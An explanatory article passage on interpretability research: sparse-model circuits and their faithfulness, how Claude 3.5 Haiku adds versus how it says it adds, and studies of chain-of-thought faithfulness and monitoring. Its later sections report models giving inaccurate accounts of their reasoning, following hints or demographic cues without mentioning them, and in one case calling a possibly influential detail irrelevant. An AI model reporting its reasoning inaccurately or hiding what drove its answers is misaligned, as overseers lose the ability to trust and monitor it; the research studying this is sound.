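On average, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on its training text. Making a model of fixed size sparser shrinks its circuits further but makes its predictions worse. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger. A larger model with the same number of nonzero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Barez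 and colleagues still list this difficulty in late 2026.

Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, for training and for use, as dense models of comparable ability. This is partly because the fastest units on an AI chip multiply solid blocks of numbers and cannot skip zeros scattered among them. On an H100 chip, the units that can skip them run at about a sixteenth of the speed. Gao and colleagues don't expect these models ever to be as efficient as dense ones, and they consider it infeasible to train a leading model this way. They would rather build sparse models up to the level of GPT-3 and look in them for patterns that may recur in dense models.

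*Sparse Transformer* (2026) takes a related approach that keeps the weights dense but lets only the most active neurons in each MLP contribute. Most of the resulting neurons respond to one recognisable thing. Making the model moderately wider can offset even extreme sparsity of this kind. But each neuron keeps all its connections, so there are many more weights to trace.

### Bridges to a dense model

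A readable sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense model that people already have. Gao and colleagues tried to link the two with bridges, which translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. They trained the sparse model and the bridges together, with a bridge before each attention layer and each MLP, and penalised poor translations. They also ran hybrids, in which one model computes the early layers and the other computes the rest, and penalised KL divergence from the dense model's predictions.

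To test the bridges, the team changed one channel in the sparse model and carried the change over to the dense one. On a prompt with a double-quoted string, they set the channel that tracks the type of quotation mark to the value it has for single quotes. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end with a colon, had a weaker effect. Both tests used four-layer models and hand-picked channels. They are good evidence that a bridge can carry a particular property across, but the two models could still compute that property in different ways.

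Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from the dense model and approximate each of its matrices by the product of two sparse ones. They did this for all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small and then retrained the nonzero entries on 20.6 million tokens of text, which gave a loss of 3.44 nats. A model that they trained to be sparse from the start, with about the same number of nonzero weights, needed 2.9 billion tokens to reach a loss of 3.45. However, they retrained the entries for low loss and not for agreement with GPT-2, so the new version may reach its predictions differently from the original.

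Yan and colleagues also found circuits for four tasks in the model trained to be sparse. On two of the tasks, removing the circuit barely hurt performance or even improved it, so the model was apparently not relying on it. This is only weak evidence against the circuits Gao and colleagues found, because about a third of the weights in this model were nonzero, compared with 1 in 1,000 in their sparsest models.

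### Readable circuits that misrepresent the model

Drori (2026) raises a more direct challenge in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori trained sparse and dense models on simple stories and largely confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, although on one of three tasks the advantage was slight and some sparse models had none. The circuits also looked readable, and Drori then checked whether they matched what the full model does.

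One check used a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to predict "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. The model had no reason to learn this, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The sensible version of the task, with "he" and "she", took about 10 nodes. Pruning can evidently create a new mechanism by removing selected parts of a model.

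The circuit for "he" and "she" also misrepresented the full model's attention. In the full model, a head attends strongly from the last word to the name, but in the circuit it attends equally to every word. This works only because the remaining values are close to zero for everything except names. Other nodes represented different things in the circuit and in the full model. One node in a punctuation circuit distinguished questions from statements, but in the full model its activation at the end of a sentence was unrelated to whether the sentence was a question.

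The most worrying result is that pruning can produce a circuit that works differently from the full model. Drori pruned using prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". Every prompt had one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed by using either the gender of the first name or the opposite of the second name's gender. Only the first method also works when both people have the same gender. The full model gets 81% of such same-gender prompts right, so it can't depend on the second method alone. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 produced a circuit that gave the right answer a probability near zero when the genders matched. Unlike the different circuits that Makou and colleagues found in Pythia models, which did the same job, these circuits behave differently when the prompts change.

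Drori blames the pruning, not the sparse training. Drori set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori suggests that averages might give more faithful circuits, but with averages even the choice between "he" and "she" takes about 100 nodes. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits are not fully faithful by a stricter standard, under which a removed node could take any value it has on ordinary text without affecting the result. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than for most because the circuit led to correct predictions of mistakes by the full model.

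### Can anyone explain a single weight?

Researchers would avoid pruning errors if they could explain each weight while leaving the rest of the model in place. A few weights in dense models have effects large enough to notice easily. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that removing a single weight can make a model unable to produce sensible text. Its perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss) rises about a thousandfold, which adds about 7 nats to the loss. According to Apple's summary of this work, *The Super Weight*, such a weight usually sits in an early MLP and produces one enormous activation, which persists through the later layers and makes very common words less likely.

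Size alone does not identify these weights. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, confirmed that removing the weights at the published locations made five models collapse. In five other models, removing weights chosen only for their size had no measurable effect.

Most weights have far smaller effects. For these, Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim aim to write a short piece of code that correctly predicts when a given weight matters (quoted in Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026, *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*). The pair set one weight to zero, run the model over a large amount of text, and collect the positions where its predictions change most. A language model reads these examples and proposes up to 100 rules, such as "the current token is a digit". Each rule can use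 the current token and a few tokens around it.

They then test each rule by switching the weight on and off. Let L be the loss of the intact model and L₀ the loss with the weight removed everywhere. Let L₁ be the loss when the weight is present only where the rule applies, and L₂ the loss when it is present only where the rule does not apply. The two scores are

recovery = 1 − (L₁ − L)/(L₀ − L)

inverse = 1 − (L₂ − L)/(L₀ − L)

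A good rule has a recovery near 1, because the weight has its effect where the rule applies, and an inverse near 0, because the weight has little effect elsewhere. To pass, a rule needs a recovery of at least 0.75 and an inverse of at most 0.25, and it can apply to at most half of all positions.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that the loss is 2.000 with the weight and 2.010 without it. Keeping the weight only where the rule applies gives a loss of 2.002, so the recovery is 1 − 0.002/0.010 = 0.8. Keeping it only where the rule doesn't apply gives a loss of 2.009, so the inverse is 1 − 0.009/0.010 = 0.1. The rule passes. A rule that picked 40% of positions at random would fail, with a recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse of about 0.6.

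One weight in Gao and colleagues' model matters when the current token is "import" or "from". This rule has a recovery of 100% and an inverse of 0%. For another weight, in the circuit for closing quotation marks, no rule about the current token alone worked, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. A rule that also used up to eight earlier tokens passed.

A rule can also pass by luck, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored the weights again on ten separate samples of new text. By their strictest count, which requires a result that is reliably better than that of an unexplained weight, these shares of the nonzero weights have a good rule:

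| Model | Training text | Weights explained |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | Python code | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | Simple stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | Simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | Varied text | 0.4% |

The paper's headline figure for sparse models is 12 to 31%. Both ends are above the strict rates, so the range must come from a more lenient count. The abstract of an earlier version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17 to 35% for sparse models and 5 to 9% for dense ones, based on a single check with new text. Most of the apparent successes in dense models disappeared under the stricter test.

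The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, which share an architecture and a training text. The order of the four models is more reliable than the exact percentages, because using a different language model to write the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points but never changed the order. The method also misses weights whose role depends on meaning, such as whether a phrase refers to a person, because the rules can't easily express that.

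Even a perfect rule predicts only when a weight matters, not what it computes. The rule for "import" and "from" doesn't show which next tokens the weight makes more likely, and a second weight with the opposite effect could have the same rule.

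## 36 + 59: how a model adds and how it says it adds

Lindsey and colleagues, who traced the path from "Dallas" to "Austin" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. They then asked the model how it got the answer, to compare its explanation with the computation.

### Two paths to 95

Given the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the model answered 95. Lindsey and colleagues describe two paths to this answer. One estimates the size of the sum. Features for adding a number near 57 lead to a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which leads to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding such a number, then to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and then to one for sums ending in 5.

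Suppose the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97. Only one number in that range ends in 5, so the two paths together give 95. The tens digit is correct without a separate step for carrying the 1.

The feature for 6 + 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table. In *Circuit Tracing*, which covers this example in more detail, Ameisen and colleagues explain why the model needs such entries. A feature is active when its total input exceeds a threshold. If the two numbers x and y contribute to that input separately, the amount above the threshold is

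f(x, y) = A(x) + B(y) − threshold

Consider a feature that should respond whenever two numbers add up to 5, as 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 do. Whatever A and B are,

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

Both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature would therefore also respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model avoids this by first detecting particular pairs and then combining the pairs that have the same sum.

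Describing the addition as two paths is a simplification. Ameisen and colleagues count three, because they separate a low-precision estimate of the answer's size from a moderately precise one. Most of the features only narrow the answer down, and almost none represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

Features for addition are unusually easy to check because there are only 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, so the team could plot each feature's activity on all of them. A feature that responds to the size of the sum produces a diagonal band, and one that responds to last digits produces a regular grid. When the team had only examples of ordinary text, they made mistakes, such as taking a feature for 6 + 9 to be one for any sum ending in 5.

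### A substitute model for one prompt

To find these paths, the team replaced the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Whereas an ordinary transcoder imitates a single MLP, each feature of a cross-layer transcoder reads the residual stream at one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

features at layer k: aₖ = JumpReLU(Eₖ xₖ)

imitated MLP output at layer m: ŷₘ = D₁,ₘ a₁ + D₂,ₘ a₂ + … + Dₘ,ₘ aₘ

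Here xₖ is the residual stream, E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate imitation and penalises having many active features. In the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 of the 30 million features are active on a typical token, and the average reconstruction error is 21.7%.

A model with these substitutes in place of its MLPs is called a replacement model. It often makes different predictions from the original, so the team adapts it to each prompt. They add the missing part of every MLP output back as an error term, and they fix the attention proportions and normalisation factors at the values they had in the original model. The adapted version then gives exactly the same output as the original, and the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

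effect of s on t = activation of s × virtual weight from s to t

If s has an activation of 2 and the virtual weight is 0.5, then s contributes 1 to the input of t. An attribution graph is the network of all these effects, from the tokens of the prompt to the answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the features and other nodes, and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The researchers then group similar features by hand and name the groups.

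The error terms are a serious gap. They affect features, but nothing in the graph leads into them, so the graph cannot show what produced them. Holding the attention proportions fixed leaves another gap, because the graph shows what information moved to the "=" sign but not why the model moved it there.

The error terms guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the paths are right. The replacement model could also reach the same result by different steps. On a prompt about capitals, ordinary transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer version merged this chain into features in the first layer. Merging makes the graph easier to read, but the addition graph may therefore show a different number of steps than the model takes.

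### Changing the digits inside the model

Experiments on the original model provide better evidence. Ameisen and colleagues reversed one group of features at a time, setting each feature to the negative of its normal value. Reversing the features for a final 6 disrupted the rest of the last-digit path but left the estimate of the size mostly intact. Reversing the rough features for 36 and 59 disrupted the size estimate but left the last-digit path mostly intact.

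When the final 6 was suppressed, the model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones place. But suppressing the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, so Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading much into the exact numbers.

The answer 98 does not rule out the schoolbook method either, because 9 + 9 is 18, which also carries a 1. The independence of the two paths is stronger evidence against it, because in the schoolbook method the tens digit depends on the last digits through the carry. Replacing the 6 + 9 feature with one for 1 + 2 would be a sharper test. The schoolbook method would then give 83, whereas a model that combined an estimate near 92 with a final 3 would answer 93.

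The 6 + 9 feature does the same job outside arithmetic problems. Lindsey and colleagues found it active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The volume numbers count up from 1959, so the year was 1959 + 36, or 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998. Since the feature has this effect in such different text, it is unlikely to be an accident of one prompt.

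These tests are coarse because the team usually altered several features together and reported the range of layers where the effect was largest. The method worked well on about a quarter of prompts, and addition is one of the successes the team chose to present.

### Does the account hold for other models?

Ameisen and colleagues found the same structure in a smaller, 18-layer model of their own. Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku because Anthropic has not published the model's weights, but they have studied addition in open models.

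The closest match is the "bag of heuristics" that Nikankin and colleagues described in 2024. They proposed that many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder, and together favour the right answer. The range gives the result's rough size, and the remainder after division by 10 is its last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Ameisen and colleagues discuss, likewise found that models represent numbers by size and by several remainders, in a way that resembles the clock procedure for modular addition.

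Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found a core of these neurons that three Llama 3 models use for equations, word problems and Python code alike. When a model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied the neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. However, the activations came from layers where the answer may already have been complete, so the corrections are weak evidence of how the model computed it.

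Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, describe a more orderly mechanism in Llama 3 and OLMo 2, with separate groups of neurons for the hundreds, tens and units digits. In 347 + 231 = 578, they replaced the activations of the units group with those from 261 + 512 = 773, and only the last digit of the answer changed, giving 573. Such swaps produced exactly the intended answer in 15% to 68.5% of additions, depending on the model and the digit, and in as few as 7.5% of subtractions.

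They also ran a test much like the sharper one suggested above, taking the new units activations from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 produces a carry. If the units group passed the carry on, the answer should have become 582. The probability of 572 rose much more, so the carry apparently comes from somewhere else. This fits a model that computes its last digit and its higher digits separately, as Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to.

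Baeumel and colleagues suggest that the heuristics may be fragments of the digit groups they describe. For example, a neuron that responds to results from 900 to 999 could equally be responding to a 9 in the hundreds place. But a separate group for the tens digit is hard to reconcile with a single estimate of the result's size, so the two-path account may need more parts for three-digit numbers.

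### When the carry is hard to predict

Many models write long numbers one digit at a time from the left, so they must produce the first digit before the later digits that may affect it. Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, argue that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B look only one digit ahead. For 147 + 293, this is enough, because 4 + 9 carries a 1 whatever the last digits are. For 147 + 255, the middle digits add up to 9, so the carry depends on the last digits, and looking one digit ahead is not enough to determine whether the answer begins with 3 or 4.

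The team calculates that this rule would get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma and the 94.6% for Mistral. The calculation treats the 19 possible sums of two digits as equally likely. But with random digits, 10 of the 100 pairs add up to 9, so guessing in those cases would give about 95%. The pattern of mistakes is stronger evidence for the rule than the overall accuracy, because both models struggled when the middle digits added up to 9 and did well otherwise.

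Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*, offer a more general explanation based on Qwen3-4B, which they had add three ten-digit numbers. They found signs that the model estimates the carry as a continuous quantity and then rounds it down:

carry potential = (sum of the next column) / 10 + (sum of the column after that) / 100 + …

For the tens digit of 36 + 59, the potential is 15/10, or 1.5, which rounds down to a carry of 1, and 3 + 5 + 1 gives 9. For the hundreds digit of 147 + 255, the potential is 9/10 + 12/100, or 1.02, so a slight underestimate would lose the carry. Errors in Qwen3-4B did cluster where the potential was close to a whole number. The mechanism again combines a digit sum with an estimate of size, but here the estimate supplies the carry.

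Wen and colleagues rely largely on probes, simple classifiers trained to read a quantity from a model's activations. A probe can find information that the model does not use. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, could read carries from the activations of Olmo-3-7B but could not reliably control them. The best method for switching a carry on or off produced the predicted answer in only 12.5% of 64 test cases, and a simpler method never did. *MIB* (2025), a set of standard tests for interpretability methods, reports an apparent success in finding a representation of the carry, but the success disappeared in tests where the carry no longer determined the tens digit.

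The general idea that models combine partial information about size and digits is well supported in small models. How they handle carries is much less settled, and Dalton calls the evidence from Claude 3.5 Haiku suggestive but not definitive.

### "Carried the 1"

Lindsey and colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the problem in a chat and told it to answer in one word. It again answered 95, and the attribution graph contained the same kinds of features as before. When they asked how it had got the answer, the model wrote, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1", and then said it had added the tens, 3 + 5 + 1, to get 9.

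This explanation is partly accurate, since the model does have a feature for adding a 6 to a 9. But the graph shows no carry, and the explanation leaves out the estimate of the sum's size, which the model used instead of carrying.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two kinds of learning. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, where people usually describe carrying. It learned to add because training strengthened whatever internal steps made the right number more likely to come next. Training does not require the two to agree. This account is plausible, but the team traced only how the model produced the answer 95, not how it produced the explanation about carrying.

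While writing the explanation, the model can still use attention to draw on activations from the position where it computed 95, so some trace of the actual method should be available. But ordinary training does little to make the model report it.

When a model writes out its steps before answering, the steps about carrying can influence the answer. Dalton blocked Olmo-3-7B's attention to individual steps in its written reasoning. In the fully trained version, blocking steps about carries changed the later predictions more than blocking randomly chosen steps did. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by contrast, wrote about carrying the 1 after it had already answered.

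Newer models are much better at arithmetic. In a June 2026 update to the informal comparison *LLM Mental Math*, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 of their multiplications right, including products of two nine-digit numbers. There seems to be no published test of whether newer models also describe their arithmetic more accurately. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the most capable Claude models it covers, Opus 4 and 4.1, did best at detecting and reporting some of their internal states, but this ability may not extend to describing a calculation. Researchers could test whether it does by suppressing either the last-digit path or the size path and asking the model what had changed. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) uses similar questions for other changes to a model's computation.

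### People also give textbook explanations

The best-known evidence that people misreport the causes of their own behaviour comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one study, shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right much more often than the pair on the far left. None mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked.

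Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by drawing on common beliefs about what causes what, without observing their own mental processes. When they asked people who had not taken part in an experiment what would have influenced the participants, the answers were much like the participants' own reports. Likewise, anyone who had learned addition at school could have written Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its sum without knowing anything about the model.

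Critics objected that the experiments were unfair to the participants. In *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes* (1978), Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller pointed out that participants often saw only one version of a situation, so they could not know what difference another version would have made. In *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980), Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report accurately on what they are attending to, especially if they think aloud during a task, but are more likely to make errors when they have to explain causes afterwards. In *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* (2014), Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stocking study. Shoppers may have worked from left to right and preferred each new pair unless it seemed worse than the last. Position would then have affected the choice only through their judgements of quality, and quality would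 have been a reasonable explanation for their choice.

The first objection only weakly defends Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation, because the model described specific steps and not the effect of a situation it had never seen. Ericsson and Simon's distinction is more relevant, since the model explained its answer after giving it.

### Did the model answer a different question?

A defender of the model could say that people who ask "how did you get that?" often want to be shown that the answer is right. A teacher who asks a pupil this usually wants a valid method, and the schoolbook method is valid and easy to check. An account of features for sums near 92 would be useless for that purpose. On this reading, the model justified its answer well, and the mistake is treating the justification as a report of how it got the answer.

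The reply is reasonable as far as the user's purpose goes, but it does not make the explanation true. The model wrote that it had carried the 1, not that carrying the 1 is one way to reach 95. If a person remembered the answer and then claimed to have carried the 1, we would accept the arithmetic but not their account of how they got the answer.

An experimenter cannot tell from a single exchange which question the model was answering. They could ask for a way to check the sum and then, separately, for the steps that produced the first answer, making clear that those steps might not follow any method taught in school. If the model described carrying both times, the ambiguity of the original question would no longer explain the mismatch between its description and its computation. But a different second answer would not prove that the model had access to its own computation, because it could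 have learned that answer from training text describing how language models add, such as the paper by Lindsey and colleagues.

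## Hints that change an answer and go unmentioned in the written reasoning

Unlike Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of its sum, a chain of thought comes before the answer and can affect it. But it could still omit other influences on the answer, and someone who read only the text couldn't tell. Researchers therefore add an influence themselves, usually a hint in the prompt, and check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

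### Counting the omissions

The experimenter asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer. They ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch. The experimenter keeps only these cases and counts how often the hint appears as a reason in the chain of thought.

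Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 100 questions with four options each. On 5 of them, it gives the hinted answer even without the hint. On the other 95, adding the hint leaves 59 answers unchanged, moves 30 to the hinted option and moves 6 to one of the two remaining options. Only the 30 answers that moved to the hinted option count toward the rate at which the model mentions the hint. If the chain of thought mentions it in 12 of them, the rate is 12/30, or 40%.

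The 6 switches to options other than the hinted one show that the model sometimes changes its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. They average 3 for each of the two other options, so about 3 of the 30 switches to the hinted option may also be due to chance. If none of those 3 mentions the hint, the model mentions it in 12 of the 27 answers that the hint changed, or 44%.

### Rates from 2023 to 2026

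The method goes back to Miles Turpin and colleagues in 2023. They swayed models with cues such as a supposed expert's opinion, and the chains of thought did not mention the cues, as Young (2026) recounts in *Lie to Me*. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Young reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that changed its answer 25% of the time, and the open model DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the models were not simply being brief.

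Young ran a similar test on 12 open models, with 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. That figure comes from a judge, Claude Sonnet 4, which decided whether the reasoning relied on the hint. Young also used a second procedure, which accepted any text containing telltale words such as "professor" and sent the remaining texts to a panel of three other models. The two procedures often disagreed:

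| Model | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Key words, then panel | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% | +30.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% | +20.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% | +9.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% | +7.7 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% | −2.6 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 81.0% | 71.9% | −9.1 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks seventh of the 12 models by the first procedure and first by the second. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young argues that a faithfulness rate is not an objective property of a model. The results for DeepSeek-R1 support this, since Young measured 74.8%, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues found. Young suggests that the newer hints were more explicit, the judge used a broader definition, and the model may have changed between the tests.

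How often models acknowledged a hint in their chains of thought also depended on the kind of hint. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that they acknowledged 79.4% of influential hints that claimed to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 35.5% of those that said the model had chosen the same answer before. Young found that a model's size was a weak predictor of its acknowledgement rate.

Many users see only the final answer, not the chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought referred to the hint, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Young describes this as suppression, but the prompt asked the model only to select an option, so a short answer with no explanation would also count as an omission.

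Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models, including more recent commercial ones. They measured how often each model chose the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and subtracted how often it chose that answer with no hint. The difference ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. These figures are shares of all questions, so they are not comparable with Young's rates. Each model answered only 60 questions, so small differences between models mean little, but GPT-5.5's 38 points are too many to be chance. Gemini 3 Flash followed hints most often but was only average in how often it left them unmentioned, so a model's tendency to follow hints is separate from its tendency to mention them.

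### Omissions in ordinary decisions

Real prompts rarely include a professor's opinion about the answer. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) looked for unmentioned influences in more ordinary material: job applications, loan applications and university admissions. A language model read a few applications and proposed factors that might matter. It then wrote two versions of each application that differed in one factor, and the team compared the decisions of seven models on the two versions. They reported a factor if it shifted decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the chain of thought cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flipped.

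Claude Sonnet 4 rejected one loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. The debt-to-income ratio was the same in both, but in its chain of thought the model treated the ratio as a decisive problem in one case and as acceptable given the applicant's creditworthiness in the other. It didn't cite religion as a reason in either case. Over 2,500 applications, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision flipped.

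Arcuschin and colleagues found effects of between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. All the gender effects favoured women, and all the effects of race or ethnicity favoured the minority group. In loan decisions, two models also favoured applications written in a formal tone. The team uses the word "bias" for all these effects in a purely descriptive sense, because an unmentioned factor can be a legitimate one.

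The method seems able to find real omissions. When the team instructed a model to apply a secret bias, they detected it in 85% of cases, and they never reported a bias that the model had stated openly. But the rewritten applications may sometimes differ in more than the factor being tested, which could distort the size or direction of an effect.

The count of mentions also makes the models look more open about their reasons than they are, because it includes texts that dismiss a factor. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographic details far more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it called them "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If such a detail affected the decision, that statement would be false, and arguably worse than not mentioning the detail at all.

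### What an omission shows

When a hint changes a model's answer and the chain of thought doesn't mention it, the chain of thought is not a full list of what influenced the answer. Readers therefore can't rule out an influence just because the text doesn't mention it. But the omission doesn't show that the model was trying to hide something, or that the rest of the text had no effect on the answer.

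Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that many omissions make a text incomplete without making it unfaithful, because no short text can cover everything a model computes. In the 2026 version, they say that missing hint words alone do not prove a text unfaithful.

One study sampled many chains of thought for each question and estimated the chance that at least one of k samples would mention the hint. When the hint came from a professor, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at k = 16 but stayed below 50% for two Llama models. It hardly rose as k increased when the hint was metadata or black squares beside an option.

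Finding at least one mention of the hint among k samples is weaker evidence than it looks, because the chance of finding one rises with k whenever the model mentions the hint at all. If each sample had a 10% chance of mentioning it, 16 samples would include a mention 81% of the time. A person who reads a single chain of thought would still find no mention of the hint nine times out of ten.

Zaman and Srivastava have better evidence that a chain of thought can affect the answer even when it omits the hint. They took chains of thought that did not mention the hint and replaced each with three dots. For Llama 3.2 3B with the professor hint, this changed roughly 20 to 40% of the answers, so those answers had depended on the text. For the other two models, the share was mostly below 20%. They also separated the hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the chain of thought, and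 found that part of the influence passed through the text even when the text did not mention the hint.

### Reasoning that a model needs but that leaves out a cause

A model may leave a hint out of its written reasoning because it settles on an answer at once and then writes a justification for it. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, ruled this out for some omissions by studying questions for which the chain of thought was necessary, meaning that the model gave the right answer less than 1% of the time when it had to answer immediately.

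One of their tasks was to identify a patient's thyroid condition from a list of ten, using laboratory values and other details. The team removed one detail at a time and estimated its influence from the drop in correct answers:

minimum share influenced = (rate with the detail − rate without it) / rate with the detail

If a model were right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it, at least 10/50, or 20%, of its correct answers with that detail would depend at least partly on it. The true share could be higher, since the detail may also have contributed to answers the model could have reached without it.

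The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of Qwen3-8B's correct answers that needed a chain of thought, and a record field called "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The chains of thought often listed such details at the start but almost never used these two in the reasoning.

Most of the influence of the patient's sex depends on its being in the record while the model writes its reasoning. Bürger and colleagues tested whether the model instead worked through the laboratory values in writing and considered sex only when computing the answer. They took reasoning that the model had written without knowing the patient's sex and stopped it where the model had settled on a diagnosis. They then added the sex to the record, without changing the activations for the text already written, and made the model answer. The late addition had only about 7% of the detail's usual effect (14% for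 the thyroxine field). Knowing the patient's sex earlier presumably changes how the model treats the other evidence, much as religion seems to have done in the loan decisions.

These results are averages and cannot show whether the patient's sex influenced any particular diagnosis. The largest model the team tested had 31 billion weights, and much larger models may behave differently.

### When following a hint takes work

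Some influences are harder to leave out of the text because the model has to compute something to use them. Scott Emmons and colleagues tested this on Gemini models in 2025, and Dhoot and Hao repeated the test on their 11 models. A simple hint gives the answer outright, while a complex one could say that the answer is the letter (X + D) modulo 4, with A = 0, B = 1 and so on. X is 23 and D is 3, so the sum is 26, which is 2 modulo 4, and the hint points to C.

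The models rarely followed complex hints without mentioning them. The largest excess over the rate without a hint was 5 percentage points, compared with 38 for simple hints. When models did follow a complex hint, they usually decoded it in the chain of thought. Dhoot and Hao caution that this doesn't show how willing the models are to leave things out, since a model might ignore a complex hint only because it cannot decode it without writing out the steps.

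In tests of how much each model needs its chain of thought for several kinds of puzzle, most models needed it to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. Even when models could decode a hint without writing anything down, they followed it silently in fewer than 30% of cases. Models therefore write out some reasoning they don't need, and further training could change that.

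How much of the written reasoning is genuine also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater* (2026), Boppana, Ma and colleagues trained probes to read the final answer from the activations of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B while the models were still writing. On easy questions that mainly require recall, the probes could identify the answer long before a reader of the text could. On difficult science questions with several steps, more of the reasoning was genuine. Stopping the models once the probe was confident cut the text by up to 80% on the easier questions and 30% on the harder ones, with similar accuracy. On easy questions, then, the models had in effect decided before they wrote much of the text.

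The thyroid results fit this pattern if we consider what the written steps are for. Decoding (X + D) modulo 4 takes steps that deal with the hint itself, so the hint appears in the text. A diagnosis also takes many steps, but none of them has to be about the patient's sex. Bürger and colleagues suggest that an influence will become visible once the model needs enough consecutive steps to process that influence itself, but they have not tested this.

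A chain of thought can be useful even if it is incomplete. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, treats it as a scratchpad that helps a model with long tasks. METR concluded that it might hold enough information for developers to monitor the model.

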